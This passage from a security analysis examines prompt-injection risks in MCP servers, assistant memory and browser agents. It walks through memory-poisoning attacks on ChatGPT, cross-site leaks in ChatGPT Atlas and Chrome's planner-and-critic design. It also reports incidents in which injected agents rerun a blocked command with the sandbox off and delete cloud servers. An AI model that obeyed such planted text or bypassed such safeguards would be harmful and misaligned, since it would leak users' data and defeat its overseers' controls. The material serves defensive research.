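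Since March 2025, servers have been able to attach annotations that describe the risk of their tools, such as whether a tool only reads data or can destroy it. According to a Model Context Protocol blog post from March 2026, clients should assume by default that an unlabelled tool can make destructive changes. But the annotations are only hints, and clients must treat them as untrusted unless they trust the server, because a malicious developer can label a dangerous tool as harmless.

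*MCP Colors* (Willison, 2025) discusses Tim Kellogg's proposal for limiting how tools combine. Someone labels each tool red if it exposes the agent to untrusted instructions, and blue if it can do something an attacker should not be able to trigger. The agent then avoids mixing the two colours. The labels have to apply to individual tools rather than whole servers, because in the GitHub case one server offered both the tool that read the issue and the tool that published the answer. The host has to enforce the rule, not the model.

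The Model Context Protocol does not yet include labels of this kind. An open proposal to add trust and sensitivity annotations was still a draft in 2026. It would bring the protocol closer to the provenance labels in CaMeL, provided that the host, not the server, decided what to trust.

### How large the exposure is

MCP is very widely used. ITmedia's *「MCPはもう特別な存在ではない」* cites a Linux Foundation figure of more than 10,000 published servers by December 2025. The protocol's main software kits have nearly half a billion monthly downloads, according to its release post for July 2026. Automated builds can download the same package many times, so this isn't a count of users or running servers. Neither figure shows what share of servers lack authentication. A scan for open servers would need to separate public information services, which may be open on purpose, from servers that expose private data.

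Dhamsania reports a test by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, in which attacks succeeded 78.3% of the time when one agent had five MCP servers. He takes the figure from another vendor's blog and doesn't give the models, the number of attempts or the result with a single server. The test therefore supports the claim that such attacks can succeed often, but it can't be used to estimate how much risk each additional server adds.

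The risk to an agent should increase with the number of servers it connects to. Suppose each server independently has a 2% chance of becoming malicious within a year. With five servers, the chance that at least one becomes malicious is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10%, and hostile text from that server enters the same context as text from the other four. The harm also grows, because the hostile text can get the model to misuse more tools.

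Other evidence suggests that much of the risk lies outside the text that the agent reads. OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes lists of common software risks, ranks mismanaged tokens and exposed secrets first on its list for MCP. Dhamsania cites an analysis, based on guidance from the US National Security Agency, that found that only two of OWASP's ten categories concern text the agent reads, while the other eight concern infrastructure such as credentials and identity. But a count of categories doesn't measure how often each problem occurs or how much damage it does. Tool poisoning can cause a serious leak even if the eight infrastructure problems are fixed.

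### Whether a simple first version was the right choice

The strongest argument for adding authorization to MCP after release is that people adopted the protocol. Before MCP, developers needed a separate connector for each combination of application and service. According to ITmedia, a shared protocol reduces the number of connectors from n × m to roughly n + m, so 5 applications and 20 services need about 25 connectors instead of 100. This benefit depends on many developers writing servers, and the designers wanted servers to be "extremely easy to build".

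Authorization would have made this harder. According to the July 2026 release post, implementers spend most of their integration time on it. The early uses were also modest. MCP's co-inventor David Soria Parra recalled in ITmedia's *MCPは「AIとツールをつなぐ」で止まらない 共同開発者が語ったこれまでとこれから* that the models of November 2024 could support little more than demonstrations. Within a year, Model Context Protocol's *One Year of MCP* (2025) called the protocol a de facto standard. A stricter first version might have protected fewer people if developers had ignored it and kept writing their own connectors.

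The second part of the defence is that hosts are responsible for consent and for security between servers. This division makes sense because only the host has the whole conversation and knows which servers the user has connected, but in practice hosts often pass the decision to the user. *MCP Tools*, by Beretta, Carlock and Pease, notes that users sometimes accept several tool calls automatically without checking the definitions, inputs or outputs. Even a careful user may not be able to judge a request to read a private repository, since the prompt may not show that a stranger's issue led to it. In Anthropic's coding study, most testers approved commands that were much more obviously dangerous.

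The main objection is that deployed servers don't change when the specification does. Dhamsania writes that servers from the protocol's first year probably still rely on assumptions that the specification has abandoned. To avoid breaking existing software, the maintainers have also promised since July 2026 to wait at least twelve months between deprecating a feature and removing it. The *MCP* release notes for the trial version of the July 2026 revision warned that the previous version might stay in use for an undetermined time.

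This policy helps developers plan upgrades, but a client may have to support old and new rules at the same time, and an attacker needs only one server that still follows the old ones. A protocol change has to be repeated in thousands of independent programs, some of which are no longer maintained, whereas a structural retrofit to a single program, such as OpenSSH's, takes effect wherever somebody installs the new version.

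The defence is therefore convincing for the local servers of 2024, but weaker for remote servers after March 2025, because a common framework existed by then. The specification could have required authorization for remote servers by default and let developers declare a server public. Older servers would still have needed an upgrade, but hosts could have treated a missing declaration as a warning.

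More changes are likely. In September 2026 Soria Parra named authorization as a priority for the coming year, because systems need to identify which user an agent is working for. The Model Context Protocol's November 2026 roadmap moves the target date for the next revision from December 2026 to 30 March 2027.

### Gateways in front of many servers

A company that can't update every server can put a gateway in front of them, a program that receives all the agents' tool calls, checks them and passes on the permitted ones. It can require a valid token for every server, including those that don't check tokens. Dhamsania recommends a gateway for any company with more than a handful of servers, since otherwise the protection depends on each server's developer.

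Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* specifies further checks. The gateway limits how often an agent may call tools, can require approval, and scans results for threats. It also compares each tool's definition with a stored copy, which would catch a rug pull. Any component that fails must deny the request, so somebody is likely to notice the failure.

The July 2026 revision makes gateways easier to build by requiring each HTTP request to carry the tool's name in a header, which a gateway can read without analysing the rest of the message. But Akamai warns that the header and the message may not match. A gateway might allow a request because the header names a search tool, while the message calls one that deletes something. The revision defines an error for this mismatch, but it helps only if the server compares the two. Older servers may not, so a gateway in front of them should read the whole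 message itself.

A gateway comes close to Anderson's reference monitor, but only for traffic that passes through it. Local servers that communicate through a pipe don't use HTTP, so a gateway on the company network never receives their calls. The company has to forbid such servers or route their calls through a similar program on each computer. A gateway that stores credentials for every service is also a valuable target, and a mistake in it affects all of those services, as the flaw in Docker's credential proxy did.

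The usual checks don't stop either of Invariant Labs' attacks. Comparing definitions detects a description that changes, but not one that was hostile when the company approved it. Scanning might catch some hostile text, but it has the same limits as Copilot's filters. In the GitHub case, the gateway would receive a request to read a private repository and then a request to write to a public one, both permitted.

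A gateway could block that sequence if it kept a record of what the agent had read earlier in the task. The latest revision removed the protocol's session identifier, so the gateway would need another way to link calls from the same task. The host already has this information, so it is a better place for such a rule.

### Separating the servers

Another remedy is to separate the servers from one another. Local servers can each run in their own container with only their own credentials, so that the currency server can't read the accounting key from a shared configuration file. IBM's *MCP Architecture Patterns & Anti-Patterns* also recommends giving each server a single purpose, which limits the damage from a compromised server and makes narrow permissions easier to define.

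Containers protect files and keys but not the model's context, so the currency server's description would still reach the model that sends the firm's mail. To prevent this, the host would have to give each server a separate context, much as Pirch and colleagues suggested for individual tool calls. The model that reads the currency server's description would then have no mail tool and would return only a number to the rest of the agent.

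This works well for a currency conversion because the answer has a simple type that ordinary code can check. It is harder for the firm's main task, in which the agent reads a supplier's message, looks up an invoice and writes a reply. The invoice has to get from the accounting server to the mailbox server, so the host needs a rule about which details may go to which recipient. In the GitHub case, a separate context for each server wouldn't have been enough, because the public issue and the private code came from the same server. The owner would have needed two connections, one with a token for the public repository and one with a token for the private ones, and a host that kept their contexts apart.

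## Assistant memory: what one session may write for the next

Separate contexts keep one MCP server's text from reaching another only if nothing carries text between those contexts. Long-term memory does, so that users don't have to repeat their preferences and plans in every conversation. When OpenAI added memory to ChatGPT in 2024, it didn't firmly separate what the user had said from what ChatGPT had read elsewhere. OpenAI's first fix left that gap open, and later limits closed only part of it.

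### How an assistant remembers

The security researcher Johann Rehberger examined ChatGPT's original memory in Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT* (2024). It worked in four steps.

1. During a conversation, the model outputs a call to a memory tool with a short fact, such as the user's name. The user may have asked for this, but according to the security firm Tenable, ChatGPT can also save something it judges important without a request.
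2. ChatGPT stores the fact and displays the notice "Memory updated".
3. In a new conversation, the stored facts appear at the end of the system prompt, the text in which the developer instructs the model.
4. The model reads the facts along with everything else in its context and can use them in any answer.

Other assistants store more and leave less to the model's choice. Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026), in *Trojan Hippo Bench*, tested four designs.

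| Design | What it stores | What returns to the context |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit list | Facts that the model saves with a tool, as in ChatGPT's original memory | The whole list |
| Extracted facts (Mem0, an open-source program) | Facts that a second model extracts from each turn and reconciles with older ones | The ten most relevant facts |
| Searchable history | All conversations, cut into short pieces | The eight pieces most similar to the user's message |
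| Sliding window | The full history, minus the oldest part once it no longer fits | Everything that fits |

Without memory, a prompt injection loses its influence when the session ends and the harness discards the context. An injection saved to memory returns whenever the harness loads it, possibly with more authority. For example, a supplier's email first reaches the model as a tool result, which developers train models to treat with caution. If the agent saves a sentence from the email, the harness can later load that sentence into the system prompt, to which models give more weight. Das and colleagues point out that defences that screen tool results don't apply to text loaded this way.

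Memory also complicates Meta's Rule of Two, which counts an agent's capabilities within one session. The small firm might let its agent read strangers' mail in one session and send private documents in another. Each session seems to comply, but if the two sessions share a memory, a stranger's text can reach the second one.

### Rehberger's demonstrations

Rehberger tested whether a Google document, an uploaded image, and a web page could make ChatGPT save false memories. The document and the image both did. The web page failed at first, but he found workarounds that sometimes worked. He concluded that OpenAI had not added a fixed rule, such as one that disables the memory tool once a conversation contains untrusted text. He guessed that a second call to a language model checked the text for instructions.

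OpenAI closed Rehberger's report in May 2024 as a model safety issue, not a security vulnerability. OpenClaw's maintainers treat reports of plain prompt injection similarly. Rehberger objected that outsiders could change or delete data in a user's profile and affect every later conversation. His objection seems right, because the memory belonged to the user and nothing outside the model checked who was changing it.

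In June Rehberger reported a more serious attack on ChatGPT's macOS app. A web page or document planted a memory that made ChatGPT leak the user's messages and its own replies in the addresses of images. EchoLeak later used image addresses to leak data from Copilot, but Rehberger's attack continued in every new conversation.

OpenAI had introduced a check for unsafe addresses in December 2023, but each app had to apply it separately, and at first only the web version did. The macOS and Android apps came out later without it. OpenAI fixed the macOS app in September 2024. Rehberger's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, published on Embrace The Red, explains that this fix stopped data from leaving by that route. A website or document could still write to memory.

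### What OpenAI changed later

According to Radware's *ZombieAgent*, by September 2025 OpenAI had stopped ChatGPT from using memory in a chat where it had already used a connector, a link to a service such as Gmail. An email that ChatGPT read through a connector could not then cause it to save a memory. ChatGPT also refused to open an attacker's web address if the address came from memory.

Radware, which sells security for AI agents, found that ChatGPT could still read its memory before using a connector, and that a file the user shared could still cause ChatGPT to write to memory. A planted memory could therefore direct ChatGPT to further instructions in the user's mailbox. OpenAI fixed the vulnerability on 16 December 2025, but Radware doesn't explain what changed.

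OpenAI explains that ChatGPT wrote saved memories only during a conversation, usually after a strong cue such as "remember". In April 2025, OpenAI added "dreaming", in which ChatGPT creates memories in the background from past chats. Bonifacic (2026), in *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier*, reported a major upgrade of this method in June 2026.

The upgraded version continually revises a broad summary of the user. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* says that memory can also draw on uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan and region, so the earlier separation between connectors and memory no longer seems to apply everywhere. The guide describes no rule that keeps text written by strangers out of the summary.

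Users can read and correct the summary, but it can omit details that ChatGPT still uses. A "Sources" list under an answer may identify the chat, file or email used for it, though the list may not include everything that shaped the answer.

ChatGPT's temporary chats can use existing memories but can't create or change them. A user can therefore open a stranger's document there without affecting memory, unless they later save the chat. But the user has to choose a temporary chat, which means recognising the risk before starting the conversation.

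### Dong and colleagues: a memory shared by many users

ChatGPT keeps a memory for each user, but some agents store requests from all users, along with the reasoning that followed, and retrieve similar ones as examples for new tasks. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an ordinary user of such an agent could corrupt its answers to other users.

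The attacker sent requests that led the agent to wrongly conclude, for example, that one patient's data was now under another patient's name. The agent saved this reasoning in its memory. When another user later asked about the first patient, the agent could retrieve the false example and repeat the mistake. The attacker could do this without being able to edit the memory or anyone else's requests.

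The researchers tested three agents with nine pairs of swapped items in each setting. For each pair they sent 10 or 15 attack requests, mixed with 30 or 50 harmless ones.

| Task | Model | False records stored | Later answers that followed them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health records, patients swapped | GPT-4 | 95.6% | 57.0% |
| Health records, medicines swapped | GPT-4 | 98.5% | 90.0% |
| Online shopping, products swapped | GPT-4 | 96.3% | 77.4% |
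| Online shopping, products swapped | GPT-4o | 99.3% | 98.9% |
| Multiple-choice questions | GPT-4 and GPT-4o | 100% | 68.9% with each |

On average, the agents stored 98.2% of the false records, and 76.8% of the later answers followed them. The shopping agent saved a record only if the user was satisfied with the result, but this didn't help because that user was the attacker. Approval protects a memory only when it comes from the person whose later sessions depend on that memory.

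The memories in these tests were nearly empty at the start, which probably helped the attacker. In the test that swapped patients, the attack's success rate fell from 68.9% with 25 harmless requests to 31.1% with 100. It stayed above 80% in the other two settings where this number varied. The models tested are also old now.

Dong and colleagues then had GPT-4o look for malicious requests. With a detection prompt written for the medical attacks, it caught 261 of 270 on the medical agents but none of the 225 on the other two agents. With a general prompt, it caught 82 of those 225 but also flagged 34 of 50 harmless requests about patients.

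Giving each user a separate memory would block the attack as tested. Dong and colleagues reply that an attacker could hijack the victim's account, but that is much harder than opening a new one. They also cite ChatGPT's "Improve the model for everyone" setting as an example of shared memory. OpenAI describes the setting as permission to use chats and memories to improve models, which is different from letting one user's assistant retrieve another's memories.

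### Das and colleagues: entries that wait

Separate memories don't help when the hostile text arrives in the user's own mail. Das and colleagues studied this case with a simulated email assistant. The attacker sends one email, and its text enters the assistant's memory when the user asks it to read the inbox. Up to 100 harmless sessions follow. The user then mentions a sensitive subject, such as tax or health, which triggers the planted instruction to send the details to the attacker. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if all the personal information in the user's message reached the attacker.

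For each subject, memory design and defence, a program revised the attack email for up to 40 rounds. The researchers then tried the best version on new cases. They tested four defences:

- Typed text only: memory stores what the user typed and nothing from the assistant or its tools.
- No writing after reading mail: once the assistant has opened the inbox, it saves nothing more in that session.
- Short entries: each stored item has at most 80 characters.
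- Labels: memory written after the assistant has read the inbox gets an "untrusted" label. A session that reads the inbox or loads such an entry can't send mail.

Each cell in the table shows the attack success rate after 100 harmless sessions, followed by the average success rate on seven kinds of ordinary task. The model is Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| Defence | Explicit list | Extracted facts | Searchable history | Sliding window |
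|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% / 74% | 80% / 94% | 85% / 99% | 100% / 86% |
| Typed text only | Not applicable | 10% / 76% | 5% / 89% | 5% / 75% |
| No writing after reading mail | 0% / 54% | 5% / 66% | 5% / 71% | 0% / 57% |
| Short entries | 85% / 59% | 20% / 79% | 30% / 89% | Not applicable |
| Labels | 0% / 51% | 0% / 65% | 0% / 71% | 0% / 57% |

Attacks worked about as well after 100 sessions as they did immediately. Keeping entries short gave the weakest protection because an attacker's instruction can be short too.

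Das and colleagues prove that labels stop this attack. The assistant can send mail only from a session without untrusted text. It wrote the planted entry after reading the inbox, so the entry is labelled untrusted, and a session that loads it can't send mail. The proof assumes that labels follow the text at every step, so it doesn't cover an agent that copies untrusted text into an entry labelled as trusted.

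Failures are concentrated in particular kinds of task, which the average success rates don't show. With labels, two kinds of task that involve replying to mail failed every time, because once the assistant has read the inbox, it cannot send mail unless a person steps in. Storing only typed text mainly affects tasks where the assistant must recall its own earlier suggestions, such as a plan it made for the user. With the searchable history, success on those tasks fell from 95% to 25%. Labels would therefore severely limit an assistant used mostly to answer mail, but might barely affect one used only for reminders.

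These results come from a simulation in which the attacker knows the assistant's instructions and memory design. They also varied with the order of the harmless sessions. With the sliding window, the attack succeeded in every case in 14 of 20 shuffled orders and much less often in the rest. Emails optimised against GPT-5-mini and reused against the larger GPT-5 succeeded 70% of the time with the searchable history, but never with extracted facts. The researchers didn't optimise emails against GPT-5 itself, so a tailored attack might do better.

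### One calendar note and four boundaries

Suppose a stranger sends the owner of the small firm a calendar invitation. The description claims that the firm's accountant has a new address and should receive a copy of every invoice. On Monday the owner asks the agent to summarise the week's appointments, and the agent saves the address as a useful fact. On Thursday the owner asks it to send an invoice to a customer. The agent loads its memory and sends a copy to the stranger.

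A developer could put a boundary in four places.

| Boundary | Monday | Thursday |
|---|---|---|
| At the write | The agent reads the note but can't save it | The memory contains no false address |
| In storage | The agent saves the note in the memory for calendar tasks | The invoicing task can't open that memory |
| At the read | The agent saves the note with a label for its outside source | The harness blocks the copy or asks the owner first |
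| In recovery | The agent saves the note | The copy goes out, and the owner can only remove the note afterwards |

The earliest boundary controls what gets written to memory. The harness could accept only text the owner typed, or ask the owner to approve anything else. Approval is weaker here because a new address for the accountant looks plausible, so the owner may approve it. ChatGPT's "Memory updated" notice was even weaker because it appeared after the memory was saved. Rehberger recommended letting users decide beforehand. He also recommended limiting how many memories ChatGPT could add at once, because he had created dozens that way.

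Separate memories block an attack only if they divide the session it enters from the session it targets. A separate memory for each employee would protect the owner's colleagues but not the owner. To protect the owner, the firm would need separate memories for calendar and invoicing tasks, but then the agent couldn't use a genuine appointment to date an invoice. In ChatGPT, project-only memory stops chats inside a project and chats outside it from drawing on each other. Jing and colleagues suggest that dividing memory may be a more durable defense than general prompt filters when several agents work together, though they don't test this.

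When a later session reads the entry, the harness has to act on the label, much as FIDES does within a session. If the harness only adds a sentence telling the model to treat the note as data, the result still depends on whether the model complies. A rule that blocks all sending after an untrusted entry loads would also stop the legitimate invoice. A narrower rule could check whether the recipient's address came from an untrusted entry, but the harness would then have to track the source of each value, as CaMeL does.

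Recovery limits how long a leak continues, but it doesn't prevent the first one. The owner needs a history of the memory and a way to restore an earlier version. OpenAI offers version history for saved memories on some plans. Restoring Sunday's version would remove the note, but also everything true that the agent has learned since. To remove only the damage, the owner would have to find every later entry that the note influenced. Jing and colleagues add that rollback becomes much harder once several agents share a memory.

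The owner also has to delete the original text. OpenAI warns that deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete a memory made from it, and that ChatGPT may form new memories from old chats if a user turns memory off and back on, so the false address could return if the owner deletes it from memory but keeps Monday's chat.

### What is hard to add later

A developer can add a rule about new memories at any time, but old entries are harder to deal with if the system didn't record where they came from. When memory was introduced, OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* explained that memories "aren't linked to specific conversations". Without that link, an entry with the accountant's address looks the same whether the owner typed it or a stranger put it in an invitation.

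The developer could label all the old entries as trusted, but any planted ones would stay active. Labelling them all as untrusted would be safe, but under the policy that Das and colleagues tested, any session that loaded one would lose the ability to send mail. Guessing the labels from the entries' content is unreliable. Dong and colleagues found that a filter based on meaning could not separate false records from genuine ones because they were too similar. The developer could also rebuild the memory from old conversations, but only if users still have them and the transcripts distinguish the user's words from tool results. Starting again with an empty memory may be the cleanest solution, though users would lose the memories they used the feature to keep.

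Summarising causes a similar problem even when every original entry has a label. As in FIDES, a summary of ten trusted notes and one stranger's note has to count as untrusted. Suppose one session in 20 reads outside text, independently of the others. Then about 8% of 50-session summaries (0.95⁵⁰) would include no session that read outside text, and the other 92% would be untrusted. A mail agent reads outside text in almost every session, so nearly all of its summaries would be untrusted.

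Reconciling facts can do more damage than merging them. A program such as Mem0 resolves contradictions between new and old facts, so the stranger's address could replace the real one. Deleting the false entry would leave the agent with no address unless the program had kept the real one.

Compaction mixes sources in the same way, because the harness replaces a long context with a summary so that the session can continue. Managed Agents keeps the full session log outside the context, so the original events can still be checked.

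A developer can preserve the distinction between what the user typed and everything else by keeping a separate summary of each. The harness could load the summary of the user's text in every session and open the other only for tasks that don't send anything out. But the assistant has to separate the two kinds of text starting with its first conversation, because nobody can reliably divide a summary that already combines them.

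## Browser agents: separation between sites, extended in Chrome and loosened in coding tools

A browser agent can carry text from one website to another within a single task, which browser developers have spent thirty years preventing web pages from doing. In December 2025, Google published a design that extends this separation between sites to the agent in Chrome. Several makers of coding tools instead put a browser inside the tool and relaxed some of the browser's rules so that the agent could preview a project or read an open page.

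### The same-origin policy

Most web pages contain scripts, small programs that run in the visitor's browser. The same-origin policy, which the University of Washington dates to 1995, stops one site's scripts from reading another site's pages. Without it, an unfamiliar site open in one tab could copy the visitor's bank details from another.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, define an origin as three parts of a page's address:

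origin = (scheme, host name, port number)

A shop's page might have the origin (https, www.shop.example, 443). A page that uses unencrypted http or leaves the "www" out of its address has a different origin, even if the same company runs it.

When the browser loads a page, it labels the page's scripts and data with the page's origin. If a script tries to read another page's data, the browser compares the two labels and refuses unless they match. Nothing an attacker writes in the script can change this comparison. The browser applies the same check to frames, which are parts of a page that come from another site, such as advertisements. The check doesn't restrict people, who can still copy an account number from one tab and paste it into another.

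Browser developers later reinforced the policy by running different sites in separate operating-system processes, an approach called Site Isolation in Chrome. This required them to rebuild some existing parts of the browser. For example, they had to rewrite the feature that searches for a word within a page so that it could search embedded frames without leaking information between processes (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026, *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*).

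### How an agent gets around it

A browser agent acts as the user, so the same-origin policy doesn't restrict it. Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested seven browser agents, and all of them saw web pages as the logged-in user would. According to Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026), this happens because the agents reuse the user's cookies, the small records that keep a person logged in. An agent can therefore read the user's bank page, keep the details in its context and type them into a form on another site. The browser doesn't block this because no script has crossed between origins.

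Roesner and Kohlbrenner demonstrated such a leak in ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser. The user visited a page with a frame from another site and asked for a summary. Hidden instructions on the page told the agent to include the frame's content and enter the summary into a form, which then sent it to the attacker. The attack also worked in the other direction, so an advertisement in a frame on a webmail page could take text from the mail around it. This second version is more worrying, because embedded frames on the modern web seldom contain secrets.

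Trail of Bits, a security firm, compares these attacks to cross-site request forgery, an old attack in which a hostile page makes the browser send requests with the user's login. In both cases the browser or its agent is a confused deputy, a program tricked into misusing its authority.

Wang and colleagues measured how often this happens. They built imitations of ten kinds of private page, such as banking and email, and five kinds of page where an attacker could post text. In each test, the agent did a task that involved private information and then visited a page with planted instructions. Atlas, running GPT-5.5, leaked the information in 99 of 150 runs, including 29 of 30 on imitation Google Forms, where the attacker writes the whole page, and 12 of 30 on imitation GitHub pages, where the attacker controls only part of the page.

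Leaks can also happen without an attacker. The researchers asked BrowserOS, an open-source browser with an agent, to summarise a page that contained a frame from another site and write the summary into a text box on the page. The agent copied the frame's private content into the box every time. When the agent visited the two sites one after the other and neither contained planted text, the researchers saw no leaks.

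### What Google designed for Chrome

*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) is Google's own account of its design, written by a member of Chrome's security team. One model, the planner, reads web pages and proposes each action. Google accepts that hostile text can influence the planner. Chrome keeps such text away from the components that check the planner, whereas CaMeL keeps it away from the planner itself.

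The first of these components, the gating function, decides which origins are relevant to the user's task. It sorts them into two sets:

- The agent may read pages from read-only origins but can't click or type there.
- The agent may both read and act on read-writable origins.

The planner can propose a new origin but can't add one itself. A variant of the second component, the User Alignment Critic, first judges whether the site is relevant. The critic is a separate model that checks each proposed action against the user's goal. It receives a description of the action but no unfiltered page content. If the critic rejects an action, the planner has to try something else and can hand control back to the user after repeated failures.

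Chrome also asks the user to confirm some steps. The table separates the decisions that follow fixed rules from those that depend on a model.

| Control | How the decision is made | What Chrome does |
|---|---|---|
| Which sites the agent may use | A model judges relevance | Withholds content from other sites and blocks actions there |
| Addresses that the planner writes | Fixed check for known public addresses | Refuses to open others |
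| Whether an action serves the user's goal | The critic judges | Carries out only approved actions |
| Visits to banking, medical and similar sites | Fixed list | Asks the user first |
| Signing in with a saved password | Fixed rule | Asks the user and keeps the password from the model |
| Purchases, messages and other sensitive actions | Mostly classifiers | Tries to stop and involve the user |

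The browser can keep content from sites outside the sets away from the planner, whatever the planner outputs. But a model selects which sites go in the sets, and it can make mistakes.

### One order for T-shirts

Suppose the owner of the small firm asks Chrome's agent to find the cheapest plain T-shirts on a price-comparison site and order twenty of them.

1. The planner proposes the comparison site. The gating function adds it to the read-only set, because the agent only needs to read prices there.
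2. The page contains an advertisement from an unrelated site. Chrome doesn't show that frame to the planner.
3. The planner picks a shop. A fixed check confirms that the shop's address is a known public one, the critic's variant judges the shop relevant, and Chrome adds it to the read-writable set.
4. A customer review at the shop contains hostile text, which leads the planner to propose opening the firm's webmail. The gating function hasn't read the review. It should see that webmail has nothing to do with buying shirts and refuse.
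5. The planner proposes putting twenty shirts in the basket, and the critic approves.
6. Chrome asks the owner before signing in to the shop. At the payment page, the agent should stop and ask the owner to confirm the order or complete it.

The fourth step shows the main benefit. The review can take over the planner, but it can't reach the owner's mail unless another model gets a fairly easy question wrong. The critic's job in the fifth step is harder. It would probably detect a gift card in the basket, but it might miss that the review had steered the agent to a more expensive shirt, because its input doesn't include the prices.

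The design also protects less when the task needs the mailbox. If the owner asks for "the shirts that Maria described in her email", webmail is a relevant site, and a stranger's message in the same inbox has the same origin as Maria's. Trail of Bits demonstrated an attack within one site by sending a hostile direct message on Instagram. When the user asked for a summary, the agent leaked contact names or parts of other messages. GitHub's MCP server had the same problem, since a hostile public issue could lead an agent to leak private code.

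Parker also notes that the simpler first version tracked only the read-writable set. The advertisement in the second step might therefore have reached the planner in that version.

### What outside researchers found in Chrome

Roesner and Kohlbrenner ran their tests in late January and early February 2026, as Google was introducing Auto Browse, which lets Chrome's agent act on pages. When they asked the agent about a page, it read frames from other origins. It read other tabs only with the user's permission, but it carried the conversation from one tab to the next. The simpler first version could explain why the agent read the frames, though the gating function might also have judged them relevant.

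The conditions for theft between sites therefore existed in Chrome. The researchers tried only a basic injection, and the attack failed because the agent's model refused to follow the instructions on the page. They also doubted the gating function, since Google hadn't explained how it determines relevance or how well it withstands malicious input. The University of Washington reports that Google, Microsoft and Brave discussed the findings with the researchers.

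In *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities*, the security firm Zenity claims to have attacked five browser agents, including Chrome's. Chrome had a block to stop its agent from opening services on the user's own computer. Zenity says it bypassed the block, and the agent then gave the attacker control of the machine through a programming tool running there. In another attack, Zenity planted false entries in the browsing history. Chrome's agent treated them as facts about the user and deleted running servers in an Amazon cloud account.

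The second attack entered through the browser's history, much like a planted memory. Parker mentions checks on tool calls as well as on websites, but checking whether the agent may read the history doesn't show who wrote it.

Zenity sells security for agents and gives no success rates or version numbers. CTech's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers* reports that some of the five vendors issued fixes, while others said the behaviour was intended. It doesn't give Google's response.

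Google did fix a different flaw in early January 2026, after Unit 42 reported it. According to *Living off the Local Model* (2026), a browser extension with only basic permissions could take over the panel that contains Chrome's agent and, from there, reach the camera, the microphone and local files. The extension was less trusted than the agent but gained its greater access, and rules about websites would not have prevented this.

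### Stricter rules for moving data between sites

Trail of Bits proposes a rule that does not rely on a model to judge relevance. The browser would keep a list of every origin whose content has entered the conversation. The agent could send requests anywhere while the list is empty, only to the listed origin when there is one, and nowhere when there are two or more. This rule would stop the T-shirt order, because the agent could not open the shop after reading the comparison site.

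Wang and colleagues' SOPGuard allows more. Like FIDES, it tracks where data came from, using origins as labels. If the agent is about to enter data into a page with a different origin, the browser pauses and prompts the user for approval. The T-shirt order could go ahead, but the user might have to approve copying the product's name from the comparison site into the shop's search box.

In the researchers' own tests, SOPGuard reduced leaks to zero and added 2% to 6% to the running time, without significantly reducing the number of completed tasks. A user who approves the prompt without reading it would still let the data through, and Anthropic's coding study suggests that many users would. Chrome has a model answer most of these prompts instead of the user, which makes the boundary less certain.

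### Five browsers inside coding tools

A coding agent can use a browser to check the web page it has just built. In October 2026 Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* reported a study of five such tools by the firm Forever Security. The researchers tested three rules that ordinary browsers follow:

- A web page can't run commands on the computer.
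- A local file that the browser opens can't read the user's other files.
- Only the browser decides what appears in the address bar.

One of the rules gave way in each product.

| Product | Rule that gave way | What the researchers achieved | State on 29 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | No commands from a page | Started a program after one keypress by the developer | Fixed on 1 October |
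| GitHub Copilot | Only the browser writes the address bar | Showed GitHub's real address above a fake login form | Fixed on 13 October |
| Codex | No reading of other files | Read files across the disk | No fix |
| VS Code | No reading of other files | Read files across the disk | No fix |
| Claude Desktop | No reading of other files | Read files across the disk | Apparently fixed, since it isn't listed as open |

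In a test of Cursor, a page contained an instruction that the agent could see but the developer couldn't. The agent asked to run the command, and the developer approved it by pressing Enter. The agent reran a blocked command with its sandbox off. The attack's success depends on the model, and it doesn't work every time.

Copilot accepted the address a page supplied for itself, checking only that the text looked like an address. The risk goes beyond fake login forms because the false address also appeared in the agent's own list of tabs. A rule that limits the agent to certain sites is only as reliable as the component that identifies those sites. Chrome, by contrast, determines a page's origin itself.

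The file attack began when the developer asked the agent to set up a project that somebody else had prepared. The agent offered a link to a file in the project, and a single click on it triggered the attack with no visible sign. On the researchers' machine, the file collected login keys and access tokens and sent them out.

VS Code and Claude Desktop restricted a local page to its own project folder, but they didn't restrict the background scripts that the page could start, which violated Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation. Codex had no such restriction. Perplexity's block on the Comet browser agent's access to local files was also incomplete, and Zenity got around it twice by writing the file's address in another form.

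Cursor's cloud service had an earlier, related flaw. According to Rapid7's *CVE-2026-61613*, a web page in the agent's browser could connect to a local part of the agent that required no login. The page could then run code in the session and reach its credentials. Cursor fixed this on 31 March 2026 by requiring authentication. OpenClaw's gateway had also trusted connections because they came from the same machine.

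### The project-trust prompt

Microsoft and Anthropic declined Forever's reports. They consider the security boundary to be Workspace Trust, a prompt that asks developers whether they trust a project's folder. In their view, a developer who trusts a project has accepted what its files may do. Anthropic nevertheless accepted a report from another firm, Noma Security, that arrived one day after Forever's. OpenAI had not replied to Forever's report of 27 July.

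Gal Weizman, who wrote up the study, answers that developers can't use an AI coding tool in a project they haven't trusted, so "everyone just hits 'Trust'". He concludes that the trust prompt doesn't protect users.

The vendors' argument is reasonable because developers routinely run a project's own programs, which on an ordinary computer can read the whole disk without a browser. A trust prompt is also useful if it stops a project from running anything before the developer has looked at it, as Claude Code's now does.

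But developers have to answer the prompt's broad question when they know least about the project. They may trust a folder to read and edit its code, and may not expect a report inside it to have more access than it would have in Chrome or Firefox. VS Code and Claude Desktop also had a folder restriction for local pages, which would have little purpose if trusting a project already gave its pages access to the whole disk. Weizman's claim of "zero protection" goes too far, since the prompt does protect people who refuse unfamiliar projects, but he seems right that it can't replace the rule about local files.

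He recommends that teams using Codex or VS Code list the projects each machine trusts and check those projects' HTML files for signs of the attack.

### A new actor and an old rule

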